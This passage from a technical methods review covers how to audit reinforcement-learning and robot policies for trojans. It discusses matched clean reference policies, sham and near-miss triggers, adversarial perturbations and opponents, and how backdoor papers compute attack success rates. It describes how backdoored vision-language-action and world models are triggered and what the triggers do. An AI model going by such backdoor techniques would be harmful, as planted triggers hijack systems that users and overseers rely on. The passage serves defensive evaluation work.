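The OpenVLA row shows the risk of using one model's tolerance to judge another. Models that are more closely related can differ nearly as much. π0 and π0-fast share the same vision and language network and differ mainly in how they produce actions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, camera changes lowered π0's score by 78.4 points and π0-fast's by 19.1. But Guo and colleagues tested 17 other perturbations and found π0 more robust than π0-fast by 5.1 points. So even the ranking of the two models depends on which perturbations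 are tested.

Good performance in the normal, or clean, scene does not reliably predict robustness either. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest clean success, 98.10%, and the lowest success under camera changes, 40.22%, although its evaluation is still awaiting verification. Across the six models, the rank correlation between clean success and average robustness was −0.37. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one.

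Extra training can change how well a model tolerates changed surroundings without changing its design. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The extra demonstrations didn't vary the arm's starting position, and the success rate when that position changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. An auditor who used the original version to judge the retrained one would accept a large drop in success as normal under a camera change that the retrained version should handle easily.

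### Perturbations optimised to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is the change, usually a very small one, that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method is a simple way to find one. It works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would do more to turn the policy away from its preferred action, then changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

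η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, η is the perturbation, and L is a loss that increases as the policy gives less weight to the action it originally preferred.

The method works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose the output depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ wᵢxᵢ. Random changes of size ε partly cancel, but changes whose signs match those of the weights all push the sum the same way and shift it by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. A typical Atari policy takes four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If all the weights were the same size, choosing the signs deliberately would shift the sum about √28,224 = 168 times as far as choosing them at random typically would. Real networks are not this simple, but the calculation shows why a policy can tolerate random noise well and still be extremely sensitive to optimised noise.

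Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made an early test of this method on policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, using four Atari games and three training algorithms. They trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes. Policies from all three algorithms were vulnerable. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the perturbed screen in that format would erase the change.

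Finding a tiny perturbation that ruins a policy is therefore no evidence of a trojan. But these results don't suggest that an arbitrary grey square would ruin a policy, because the attack uses the policy's gradients to compute a new perturbation for each screen, whereas a simple trigger is the same pattern every time.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues also found that perturbations computed for one policy harmed others trained on the same game, though usually less. If an auditor optimises a pattern against the suspect policy and then shows it to a clean one, the suspect policy will probably lose more even without a trojan, because the pattern exploits its particular weights. D would then be positive even though nobody had tampered with the policy. It would be fairer to also run the search against clean policies and measure how much harm it can do to them.

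Later work showed that some ordinary changes do as much harm as optimised ones. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared the two in five Atari games, measuring how much of the gap between a policy's normal score and the game's minimum score each change removed. Shifting the whole image by one or two pixels removed 98.5% of the gap in BankHeist, 86.5% in JamesBond and all of it in Pong, while an optimised perturbation removed 98.2%, 45.1% and 99.5%, respectively. These are averages of ten runs, and the JamesBond figures are quite uncertain.

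The comparison is limited because the optimised method looks for the smallest change that alters the policy's choice of action, which isn't necessarily the most harmful one. Korkmaz also set the strength of the ordinary changes separately for each game; rotations, for example, ranged from 1.4° to 5°. The results therefore show that simple, harmful changes exist for these policies, but not how often a randomly chosen simple change would be harmful. Still, a one-pixel shift could easily happen by accident if an auditor's software crops the screen differently from the training software. The suspect policy might then fail before anyone has shown it a trigger.

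Training a policy on adversarial perturbations can make it less vulnerable to some changes but more vulnerable to others. In Korkmaz's tests, modest increases in brightness caused adversarially trained policies to collapse but had a negligible effect on ordinary ones. Blurring the screen in BankHeist removed 98.3% of the ordinary policy's score gap, but only 0.3% of the gap for a policy trained with one adversarial method. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), an earlier study, gives a partial explanation. The smallest perturbations that fooled adversarially trained policies were more concentrated in the low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image, than those that fooled ordinary policies.

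*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds, in its review of earlier work, that policies trained on different tasks learn similar adversarial directions, which are patterns of change in the input that harm them. A pattern that harms many clean policies across several games probably comes from something common to ordinary training, so finding the same weakness in a suspect policy is little evidence of tampering.

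### Opponents that behave strangely

In a two-player game, an opponent can change what a policy observes just by moving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play against each other. They kept each trained policy, the victim, fixed and trained a new opponent to beat it, using less than 3% as much training time as the victim had. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The new one fell down in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time.

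To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against a normal one. So the runner could physically win, but seeing the adversarial blocker made it fail. The runner's internal activations were also very different against the adversarial blocker than in normal play.

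Strange behaviour alone was rarely enough to win that game. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, both there and in sumo wrestling, but they won 30 to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. It would therefore be quite suspicious if a runner collapsed after a short, odd sequence of moves that nobody had optimised against it. A similar failure in the penalty game would be much weaker evidence of a trojan.

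These results also make it harder to identify trojans that react to an opponent's moves, as in *BACKDOORL*. Useless-looking moves that beat one particular policy are not necessarily a trigger, since the contorted blocker made such moves and beat a policy that nobody had trojaned.

Further training against the adversarial blocker protected the runner from it, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found another opponent that worked, this time by physically getting in the way. So an untampered policy can lose one such weakness and still have others. The weaknesses also vary between training seeds. In humanoid sumo, where a player that falls loses, the adversarial opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling opponent. Against two victims trained from other seeds, kneeling won only 62% and 45% of the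 time, less often than normal opponents did.

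## Choosing the reference policies and the control perturbations

The sumo victims came from the same training procedure but still reacted differently to the same kneeling opponent, and a less closely related policy could give a less accurate baseline. Reference policies, the standard policies used for comparison, should therefore match the suspect in everything except the tampering. A researcher who inserted the trojan herself can come close to this by repeating her training procedure without the poisoned episodes. She also has to choose which other perturbations to test, because testing the trigger alone can't rule out some explanations other than a trojan.

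Ashcraft and colleagues had to choose both reference policies and control perturbations when they trained clean and trojaned policies for four tasks. In LavaWorld, an agent has to get through the single gap in a line of lava. Randomized LavaWorld has ten scattered lava squares, Colorful Memory has coloured walls, and Modified Safety Gymnasium is a driving task.

### Matching the reference policies

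The reference policies should be trained with the same learning algorithm as the policy under test, because the algorithm affects which perturbations do harm. Ordinary Atari policies tolerated modest increases in brightness that made adversarially trained ones collapse, so a reference policy trained by a different method can make a harmless trigger look destructive.

Reese and colleagues found that the best IARPA detectors correctly classified driving policies as clean or trojaned about 95% of the time for shallower networks and 84% for deeper ones. These figures suggest that a difference in depth alone can affect a comparison between clean and trojaned policies, although they don't measure natural sensitivity.

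The references' training data should also match the suspect's, apart from the poisoned part. In the driving task, half of the policies were trained with two wandering blocks and half with four. Suppose the suspect was trained with four and the references with two. If the references do badly in a triggered scene with four blocks, the two extra blocks may be the cause. The comparison would then overstate natural sensitivity and could hide a trojan.

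The trigger has to stay out of the reference policies' training, except where the unmodified environment produces it by chance. Training them on the same episodes as the trojaned policy, trigger included, but with the proper reward would teach them to ignore the trigger, and they would meet the baseline condition for that reason alone.

Training the reference policy only in clean environments creates a smaller problem. Ashcraft and colleagues usually trained trojaned policies in ten parallel environments, eight clean and two poisoned. A reference trained in ten clean environments for the same number of steps gets a quarter more clean training than the trojaned policy. Giving both the same amount of clean training leaves the reference with less training overall. Neither choice is clearly right, so a researcher could try both.

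Reference policies can easily end up with less training than the trojaned policies they are compared with. In LavaWorld, training of a clean policy stopped once its success rate passed 98%. A trojaned policy had to pass 98% without the trigger and 95% with it at the same check, so it would usually have trained for longer. Something similar may have happened in Colorful Memory, where 310 of 360 trojaned policies reached 95% success on the ordinary task, compared with half of the clean ones. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the extra training needed for the trojan might explain the difference. Less thoroughly trained references may be more easily disrupted by changes in the environment, which would make the trojan's effect look smaller than it is. Training each reference for as many steps as its trojaned counterpart avoids this problem.

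If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, the references should start from that model too. Reese and colleagues say that repeatedly fine-tuning one source model is likely to give networks with similar weights, while training from scratch gives much more varied ones. References trained from scratch may therefore have weaknesses that the suspect's family lacks. But if the source itself contains the trojan, the references would inherit it and fail under the trigger just as the suspect does, so D would be near zero. References made by repairing a model, like the matched controls in *When the World Lies*, carry the same risk if the repair could leave part of a trojan behind.

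Even a perfectly matched procedure needs several training seeds, and how many depends on how much the policies vary. The individual results matter as well as their average. Clean policies with one network design met the trojan's success criterion in Randomized LavaWorld 25% of the time on average. They may all have scored about 25%, or a few may have scored 90% and the rest almost nothing. If a few did score 90%, a suspect with the same score might also be a clean policy of that kind.

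### Showing the trigger to clean policies

Once the references exist, the following tests address different innocent explanations for the suspect's failure.

| Test | Innocent explanation it checks |
|---|---|
| Trigger on the references | The trigger disrupts any policy of this type |
| Sham trigger on the suspect | The suspect is unusually fragile and fails under any change of this size and kind |
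| Sham trigger on the references | The sham is simply milder than the trigger |
| Near-miss trigger on the suspect | The suspect reacts to a broad feature, such as anything grey in the corner |

*BAFFLE* applied its triggers to clean agents for the reason given in the top row. The clean agents lost 3.3% of their performance on average and the poisoned ones lost 27.4%, so about 24 percentage points can be attributed to the tampering. The clean agents lost 4.0% in the robot control tasks and 1.3% in the driving task, where the trigger was relatively smaller, so a baseline measured on one task can't be used for another.

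A trigger can also produce the target behaviour without a trojan. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* that pasting a small picture of the attacker's chosen subject into a photo may lead even a clean captioning model to describe that subject.

Ashcraft and colleagues report how often clean and trojaned policies met the trojan's success criterion in the triggered versions of their tasks.

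| Task | What counts as triggered success | Trojaned policies | Clean policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Entering any lava square | 98% | N/A |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Entering a lava square of the cross, if the agent saw it | 93% | 23–25% |
| Colorful Memory | Choosing the wrong object | 100% | 2–5% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Reaching the red circle | 98% | 3–4% |

In Colorful Memory and the driving task, the clean policies almost never showed the trojan's target behaviour, so the trigger alone doesn't produce it in either task.

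The missing figure for LavaWorld matters because natural sensitivity is a serious possibility in that task. The agent's observation consists of 147 numbers, normally between 0 and 10. The trigger either adds a constant between 20 and 200 to every number or multiplies every number by a constant between 10 and 24, then wraps the results around at 256. A clean policy would receive inputs unlike any in its training and might do almost anything. Since entering any lava square counts as success, a clean policy that entered the lava by accident would meet the criterion. Accidents alone seem unlikely to produce a rate of 98%, but without the missing figure we can't tell how much of that rate is due to natural sensitivity. Ashcraft and Karra left a similar gap in Atari Boxing. One trigger multiplied the game's memory readings by ten, and the trojaned policy's average score fell from 52 to −66, but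 they report no clean policy's score under that trigger.

The 23 to 25% in Randomized LavaWorld is harder to interpret, and Ashcraft and colleagues don't explain it. Part of it probably comes from episodes in which the agent never saw the cross, where reaching the goal counts as a success.

Suppose episodes of that kind account for all of the clean policies' successes and make up 24% of the total. A trojaned agent has no reason to act differently before it sees the cross, so about 24% of its episodes would count as successes regardless of the trojan. The other 69 points of its 93% success rate would come from the 76% of episodes in which it did see the cross. In those episodes, the trojaned agents would have entered the cross 91% of the time and the clean agents never, so the trojan's effect would be larger than the 69-point difference between the overall success rates.

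Ashcraft and colleagues placed the cross in or near the agent's view during training to make sure the agent saw it. If they did the same in testing, few agents would have missed it, and the clean policies' successes would need another explanation. The clean agents might have walked into an unfamiliar shape by mistake, which would be natural sensitivity. Separate success rates for episodes in which the agent did and did not see the cross would settle the question.

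None of these rates measures how well the clean policies still did their ordinary task. A clean driving policy that drove around between the blocks until time ran out would reach neither circle and wouldn't count towards the 3 or 4%, so its ordinary success could have fallen a long way without changing the figure in the table. The memory task also has a time limit, so an agent that doesn't choose the wrong object may not have chosen the right one either. Checking the baseline condition would require rescoring the same triggered episodes with the original reward.

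### Sham triggers and near misses

Testing the trigger on clean policies can't rule out that the suspect is an untampered policy from an unlucky training run. Suppose the references lose 5 points under the trigger and the suspect loses 60, so D, the difference, is 55. The researcher then shows all of them a sham trigger. If the references again lose 5 points but the suspect loses 55, D for the sham is 50. Only 5 points are specific to the trigger, and the suspect is probably just fragile. If the suspect loses only 5 points under the sham, general fragility is a poor explanation for its loss of 60 under the trigger.

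The reference policies also have to be tested under the sham perturbation, because the sham might be too mild. If they lose 20 points under the trigger and 2 under the sham, the suspect policy's small loss under the sham is only weak evidence of a trojan.

A good sham for the cross in Randomized LavaWorld would be five lava squares in an X, placed where the cross would have been. The X has the same amount of lava as the cross and blocks about as much of the grid. There are 126 ways to put five lava squares into a three-by-three area, so a researcher can make many shams. In the driving task, the sham could be two blocks that follow the car at the same distance but at other angles. This would check whether the car reacts badly to any pair of blocks that stays close to it.

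Colorful Memory effectively includes a sham test, although Ashcraft and colleagues report no dedicated one. The walls have random colours in every ordinary episode, and each random sequence is a change of the same size and kind as the trigger. The selected trojaned policies chose the right object in 100% of ordinary episodes, so odd combinations of wall colours didn't generally disrupt them.

A single sham perturbation may happen to hit an unusual weakness in the policy, or miss one that most others would hit. With 19 shams, a trigger that is no different from them has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most harmful of the 20 patterns. This assumes that nobody chose the trigger for the harm it does to the suspect policy, so the calculation fails if an auditor found the trigger by searching for something that makes the policy collapse.

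Near-miss triggers test how specific the policy's reaction is. Moving one lava square of the cross to an empty corner of its block gives 20 possible near misses. If a policy walks into the cross but treats all 20 variants as ordinary lava, its training probably taught it that exact shape. A policy that is merely confused by dense groups of lava would probably have trouble with the variants too.

The IARPA team built this kind of specificity into some of its image classifiers. During training, it also put the trigger patch on images from classes the trojan wasn't supposed to affect, and kept their correct labels. Without these examples, a network could learn to give a particular answer for any image with the patch. Reese and colleagues also describe triggers that work only in one part of the image or only in one colour. For such a trojan, the same patch in another place or colour is a natural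 near miss.

Trojans aren't always this precise, and some Colorful Memory agents misbehaved without the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues added near matches to the training in what they call close-to-trigger environments, where they changed the colours of a few of the trigger's squares and rewarded the correct choice. Of the ten parallel environments, four were then ordinary, four were close-to-trigger and two contained the real trigger. They don't report how often the trojan activated by accident before or after the change.

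For the nine-square trigger, 45 colour sequences differ from it in one square and 900 in two. Random walls come within two squares of the trigger only about once in 10,700 episodes, so if early agents with this trigger often misfired in ordinary episodes, they must have been reacting to much looser resemblances. Some agents had a shorter trigger of three squares in the starting room. Random colours match at least two of those squares in about one episode in 14, so ordinary testing could easily reveal a trojan of that kind. They match all three about once in 216 episodes, so a researcher who measures performance in the clean environment should check that the trigger is absent.

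A response to only the exact pattern suggests a trojan, but a response to near misses as well doesn't rule one out, because a carelessly trained trojan also responds to them. An auditor can combine the near-miss test with the shams, since such a trojan may respond to a cross with one square out of place but probably won't respond to an X.

### Triggers that change the task

Some triggers, such as a grey square in the corner of the Breakout screen, don't change how hard the game is. Others are physical objects that can get in the agent's way. If two blocks stop a car from reaching its goal, even a perfect driver earns less reward, so the loss doesn't come from a weakness in the policy. Under the baseline condition, this loss would still count as natural sensitivity.

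To separate the two, let J\*(E) be the highest return that any policy could earn in the environment E. A policy's shortfall is the difference between this best return and its own:

S(π, E) = J\*(E) − J(π, E)

The standard policy's loss under the trigger then has two parts:

J(π, E) − J(π, E′) = [J\*(E) − J\*(E′)] + [S(π, E′) − S(π, E)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the trigger makes the task, and the second measures the policy's own reaction to the trigger. Suppose the best possible return falls from 100 to 70 when the blocks appear, and a standard policy's return falls from 95 to 63. The policy loses 32 points, but 30 of them were unavoidable, and its shortfall from the best possible return grows only from 5 to 7. For a trigger like this, the baseline condition makes more sense as a limit on how much the shortfall grows, which is 2 points here.

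D needs no such correction as long as both policies can still do the task, because the unavoidable loss appears in both policies' results and cancels out. But D is uninformative if the trigger makes the task impossible, because every return is then at its minimum.

In a small grid world, a computer can calculate the best return by searching the whole map for the shortest safe route. This slightly overestimates what the agent can achieve, since it sees only a seven-by-seven part of the grid and can't plan the whole route in advance. In Randomized LavaWorld, each extra step reduces the reward by 0.9/250 = 0.0036, so a ten-step detour around the cross lowers the best return by only 0.036. A much larger loss in a clean policy would mean it had walked into lava or failed to reach the goal in some episodes.

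Where no such search is possible, a researcher can train more policies in the triggered environment with the original reward. These show roughly what a policy can still achieve there, but they would make poor references because they were trained with the trigger. Their best return is a lower estimate of J\*(E′), because a better policy may exist.

The driving task shows why this matters. Ashcraft and colleagues say that the car can push the blocks, but that pushing slows it down and may send it into the red circle. Reese and colleagues say that the same blocks don't obstruct the car in the ordinary setting. The trojaned policies' results help resolve this disagreement. The trigger swaps the two circles in their reward and leaves the rest of it unchanged, so the triggered task is about as hard as the ordinary one unless the blocks interfere. These policies averaged 31 without the trigger and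 32 or 33 with it. A policy with enough practice evidently loses nothing on average when the blocks are beside it, although a particular arrangement, such as a block directly in front of the car, could still hinder it.

If the clean policies' ordinary performance fell under this trigger, the cause was probably their own sensitivity and not a harder task. The clean policies showed a small sign of such sensitivity. They reached the red circle in 3 or 4% of episodes with the trigger, but in at most about 1% without it, since they reached the green circle 99% of the time.

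### Keeping only the runs that worked

Training a trojan often fails. Across a wide range of settings in Randomized LavaWorld, only 99 of 741 poisoned policies (13%) reached 95% success on the triggered task. On the ordinary task, 622 of the poisoned policies and all 496 clean policies reached that level. At least 523 poisoned policies therefore reached 95% on the ordinary task but not on the triggered one.

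For their main comparison, Ashcraft and colleagues selected trojaned policies that had reached at least 90% both with and without the trigger. This is reasonable for showing what an attacker can do, since an attacker would also discard failures and, at this rate, would need seven or eight training runs for each success. But the average of 93% then describes only the successful trojans, and the usual effect of poisoning the training data must be considerably smaller.

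Selection also makes the two groups less comparable. The researchers chose the trojaned policies partly for how strongly they responded to the trigger, but didn't choose the clean ones that way. If clean policies vary a lot, picking the most responsive 13% of them would also raise their average. The published averages don't completely rule out that selection explains the whole difference. The clean policies average 25%, so as many as 27% of them could in principle score above 90%. That seems very unlikely for policies that avoid lava almost perfectly in ordinary layouts, but the individual scores would remove the doubt. A researcher could also select the most responsive 13% of the clean group and compare them with the trojaned policies.

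Stopping rules also select for luck, though less obviously. In LavaWorld, Ashcraft and colleagues tested each policy on 100 episodes after every 100,000 training steps, for up to 5 million steps, or 50 tests. A policy whose true success rate is 95% has only about a 4% chance of scoring above 98% in one test. If it stayed at that level for all 50 tests, it would have about an 85% chance of scoring above 98% at least once, and the score that ended its training would exaggerate its ability. Testing every finished policy again on new episodes removes this bias for both clean and trojaned policies.

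The driving task largely avoids these problems. Ashcraft and colleagues trained ten clean and ten trojaned policies for each of four network sizes and kept all 80 regardless of success rate. In their wider set of runs, 239 of 240 trojaned driving policies learned the triggered behaviour. Selection therefore explains almost none of the gap between 98% and 3 or 4%, and the two groups match in network size. The Colorful Memory comparison, however, uses 24 clean and 24 trojaned policies, all selected for a 100% success rate. Clean policies that perform perfectly may be more robust than typical ones, so they could understate how an ordinary clean policy would react to the trigger. If the suspect policy's clean success rate is 95%, references that score about 95% would be a fairer comparison.

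## Choosing what to measure

Once a researcher has reference policies and control perturbations, she has to decide what to record when the trigger appears. Kiourti and colleagues state the baseline condition in terms of return. Researchers who study targeted trojans often check whether a clean policy shows the target behaviour under the trigger, which can give a different result.

### Lost return without the target behaviour

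Let B(π, E) be how often, or how strongly, a policy π shows the target behaviour in environment E. The baseline condition then has two readings, each with its own tolerance:

Unchanged return: |J(π, E) − J(π, E′)| < ε2

No target behaviour: B(π, E′) − B(π, E) < ε3

The trigger in *When the World Lies* is a small red patch in the camera image. In the walking task, it satisfies both readings, because the clean controller's return stays at 940 and its actions don't move towards the target. In Reacher, where an arm has to reach a goal, it satisfies only the second reading. The clean controller's success rate falls from 81% to 52%, but the arm still doesn't tend to move in the attacker's direction.

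The paper measures this tendency with a cosine. An action is a list of numbers, one for each joint or direction of movement. For the controller's action a and the attacker's target action a\*,

cos(a, a\*) = (a · a\*) / (‖a‖ ‖a\*‖)

The cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), and the paper averages it over the steps when the trigger is present. The average for clean controllers was about 0 in all four tasks that use a planner, which searches for good actions by simulating them in the world model.

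| Task | Clean controller, success without → with trigger (%) | Poisoned controller, success without → with trigger (%) | D (points) | Poisoned controller's cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing an object) | 96 → 94 | 82 → 1 | 79 | 0.88 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 87 → 87 | 87 → 29 | 58 | 0.89 |
| Reacher | 81 → 52 | 78 → 11 | 38 | 0.95 |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 68 → 60 | 67 → 25 | 34 | 0.69 |

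The cosines are good evidence for the targeted hijack that *When the World Lies* claims. The success rates support a weaker claim for Reacher, because the patch lowers a clean controller's success rate by 29 points and the poisoned one's by 67. The tampering evidently redirected the arm, but only about 38 of the 67 points can be attributed to it. That figure is approximate because the clean models had extra fine-tuning that the poisoned ones in the table did not.

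Reacher has the highest cosine in the table and the second-lowest D. This is partly because of the clean controller's own loss and partly because of the tasks. In TwoRoom and Cube, some goals remain reachable even when the controller follows the attacker's target, so the poisoned controllers still succeed about a quarter of the time.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. A trigger might make a clean Breakout policy stand still while the ball is far away. This wouldn't lower its score, but it would look like a working trojan if the target action is to do nothing. Lin and colleagues checked for this kind of false activation in their image-captioning attack by measuring a clean model's attack success rate under each type of trigger. It was 43% for one type and 2% or less for three others.

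### What an average cosine can hide

In another of the walking robot's tasks, running, the attack was strong even though the poisoned controller's cosine under the trigger was only 0.33. Four of the six joints followed the target almost exactly, and the other two moved just as consistently in the opposite direction. The two reversed joints cancel out two of the four, which leaves an average of about 2/6. The poisoned controller's return fell from 445 to 40 under the trigger, while a clean controller's fell from 579 to 540.

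The cosine also does not depend on the size of a movement, so a tiny movement in the right direction scores 1. *When the World Lies* therefore also counts the joints whose average movement comes within 0.2 of the target value. The clean controllers had no such joints in any task.

A clean controller's cosine isn't always near 0. In a test that varied how many steps ahead the controller imagines during training, clean controllers had cosines of 0.06, −0.33 and −0.31 under the trigger, although they kept 95 to 101% of their return. Their ordinary movements may simply point away from the target. Other controllers might move partly towards it without any trigger, so the target behaviour needs its own difference in differences:

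D_B = [B(π_T, E′) − B(π_T, E)] − [B(π, E′) − B(π, E)]

The paper's Step-ASR, the share of triggered steps on which the cosine exceeds 0.8, has no such baseline. Reacher's actions have two dimensions, so a cosine above 0.8 means the arm moves within 37° of the target direction on either side. An arm moving in random directions would do this on 74/360, or about 20%, of steps. In a task with six joints, the figure is about 1.5%.

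The original poisoned Reacher controller had a Step-ASR of 95%, which chance can't explain. After three repairs based on fine-tuning, the score was between 27% and 39%, and the paper treats this as evidence that more than a quarter of the actions still follow the backdoor. But the lowest score is only about 7 points above the rate for random movement. Real controllers don't move at random, so the best comparison would be a clean controller's Step-ASR under the same patch, which the paper doesn't report.

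### Attack success rates and ordinary failures

Papers often summarise an attack in a single attack success rate (ASR), but they calculate it differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on vision-language-action models, use three scores. For attacks that try to make the robot fail in any way, they use

ASR_u = 1 − SR

where SR is the task success rate under attack. Their second score is the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout, and their third is the share of triggered trials in which the robot carries out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions.

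The first score, ASR_u, counts every ordinary failure as a success for the attacker. An adversarial attack called UADA had an average ASR_u of 39% on the model SpatialVLA. SpatialVLA copies that carried the benchmark's own trojan, BackdoorVLA, failed 39 to 43% of the same tasks with no trigger present. The pattern across the four sets of tasks is also similar. UADA scored 83% on the hardest set, where the copies failed 77 to 86% of tasks without a trigger. It scored 16 to 34% on the other three, where the copies failed 22 to 30%. The comparison is rough because the copies were trained differently from the model that UADA attacked, but UADA may have had almost no effect on SpatialVLA. Li and colleagues acknowledge that failures may come from the model's own limitations and call for more refined evaluation.

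Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, use the relative drop in the trojaned model's success rate:

ASR = (CTSR − SR_trigger) / CTSR

The formula (CTSR − SR_trigger)/CTSR, where CTSR is the success rate without the trigger and SR_trigger is the rate with it, removes the failures that happen without the trigger. But it can't separate a trojan's effect from the effect the trigger would have on any policy. For the clean Reacher controller, which has no trojan, it gives (81 − 52)/81, or about 36%.

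In Xu and colleagues' attack, a red dot with a radius of five pixels appears when the gripper comes within 15 cm of an object, and the trojan makes the arm drift off course. They report an average attack success rate of 93.2% for one model and 92.7% for another. They give the clean models' success rates only without the dot, so the dot's effect on a clean model is unknown, though an indirect comparison suggests it is small. When they halved the poisoned data, which left some tasks with no poisoned examples, the attack success rate dropped considerably even though the dot stayed the same. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from the poisoning.

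*BadVLA* (2025), an untargeted attack, does include an unpoisoned model's success under the trigger in its formula:

ASR = min(1, (1 − SR_w / ŜR_w) · (SR_w/o / ŜR_w/o)) · 100%

Here "w" means with the trigger and "w/o" means without it. Rates with a hat are for the unpoisoned baseline model, and the others are for the poisoned model. The first factor compares the two models under the trigger, and the second lowers the score if poisoning has damaged ordinary performance. Replacing the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one would give a score of 0.

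The three formulas give quite different results for the Reacher controllers under the red patch.

| Formula | Clean controller | Poisoned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − SR | 48% | 89% |
| Relative drop | 36% | 86% |
| *BadVLA* formula | 0% | 76% |

However, the baseline's result under the trigger often has no effect on the *BadVLA* score. If the poisoned model never succeeds under the trigger, SR_w is 0 and the first factor is 1, whatever the value of ŜR_w. This happened in 13 of the paper's 15 results. In one of them, where a robot has to pick up a drinks can, the trigger cut the baseline's success from 80% to 70% and the poisoned model's from 70% to 0%, for an ASR of 87.5%. The ASR would still have been 87.5% if the trigger had cut the baseline's success to 10%.

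The success rates are therefore more informative than the score. With OpenVLA, the baseline lost at most 3.4 points under any of the three triggers (a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick), while the poisoned models lost at least 88, so natural sensitivity explains very little of the poisoned models' loss. The drinks-can result is less certain because all the success rates in that group of tasks are multiples of 10%. If each rate comes from ten trials, the baseline's 10-point drop represents only one additional failure.

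### What each measure detects and misses

Researchers can choose among several measures of behaviour, and none of them covers everything.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Any loss of reward, even a partial one | Changes in behaviour that cost no reward |
| Task success | Failure to finish the task | Partial losses and temporary hijacks |
| Target-action share | Movement towards a known action | The harm done, and any other change in behaviour |
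| Action-distribution distance | Any change in the choice of actions | Whether the change matters |
| Time to failure | How quickly the policy fails | Policies that survive without achieving anything |

A researcher who records only task success can miss a trojan completely. In a Reacher experiment from *When the World Lies*, the patch appeared only during steps 100 to 199 of each episode. The average cosine was 0.02 before the patch appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards. Once the patch had gone, the arm returned to its original goal and completed the task every time.

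Target-action share is the usual measure for trojans that aim at one action. *SleeperNets* (2024) defines attack success as a high probability of choosing that action when the trigger is present. The share is a poor measure of harm, because a policy can take a harmless action many times or cause a disaster with a single action. In a driving task from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the target action is to merge right, and the return falls sharply when the car merges into other cars.

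A distance between action distributions doesn't require a known target. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes a backdoor as a shift in the policy's behaviour in triggered states towards a distribution that the attacker wants. One way to measure the size of the shift is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π(a | s′)|

Here s is a state and s′ is the same state with the trigger added. The distance is 0 if the policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both states, and 1 if it never chooses the same action in both. A policy that goes left 90% of the time without the trigger and 10% of the time with it has a distance of 0.8. If left and right are equally good, this shift doesn't reduce the reward.

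The action distributions with and without the trigger have to be compared on the same recorded states, because a policy that reacts to the trigger soon reaches different states. But recorded states can't show whether a small deviation would grow into a failure. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) includes a measure of action distribution shift in its tests of whether defenders can detect its attacks, and evaluates policies on 100 recorded frames. Tests like these also need full episodes to show how the trigger affects the task.

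Time to failure gave a clear result in Breakout, but it depends on when the trigger appears. In the attack by Xu and colleagues, the red dot has little effect if it first appears when the gripper is 5 cm from the object, because the drift has too little time to build up. When policies are compared, the trigger should therefore appear at the same point in the task for each one.

### When the standard policy has little left to lose

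If the trigger already brings the standard policy's return close to the lowest possible value, J_min, little room remains for a trojan to show an additional effect. With equal clean returns, this floor effect limits D to the standard policy's remaining return:

D ≤ J(π, E′) − J_min

Reacher's clean controllers still succeed 52% of the time under the patch, so D can be at most about 52 points. The poisoned controllers' success rate under the patch is 41 points lower, which is 79% of that maximum. This percentage is also the first factor in the *BadVLA* formula, so the formula partly corrects for the limit on D.

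The correction becomes unreliable when the standard policy rarely succeeds under the trigger, because the suspect's success rate then has little room to fall below it. Suppose the standard policy succeeds in two of 50 triggered episodes and the suspect in none. That is a 100% drop relative to the standard policy, so if the suspect's clean performance is normal, the *BadVLA* formula would give it a score close to 100%, even though the two policies differ by only two episodes. If the standard policy never succeeds under the trigger, the formula divides by zero.

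A policy's return can also be near its minimum before the trigger appears. *When the World Lies* tried to remove the trojan from a walking robot's world model by fine-tuning it aggressively on a small amount of clean data. Afterwards, the controller's return was 52 without the trigger patch and 59 with it. A clean model given the same treatment scored 51 and 43. A fully hijacked walker earns about 42, so these returns could barely fall further, and the result can't show whether the trojan survived. With more data, the same repair left the poisoned model with a return of 648 without the patch and 670 with it. A working trojan could have lowered that return by about 600, so the repair probably worked, although it also reduced the original performance by about a third.

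Measuring the target behaviour avoids this kind of floor, as long as the policy still acts. Target-action share has a ceiling instead, because a trojan can't raise it much if the trigger already makes a clean policy take the target action 95% of the time.

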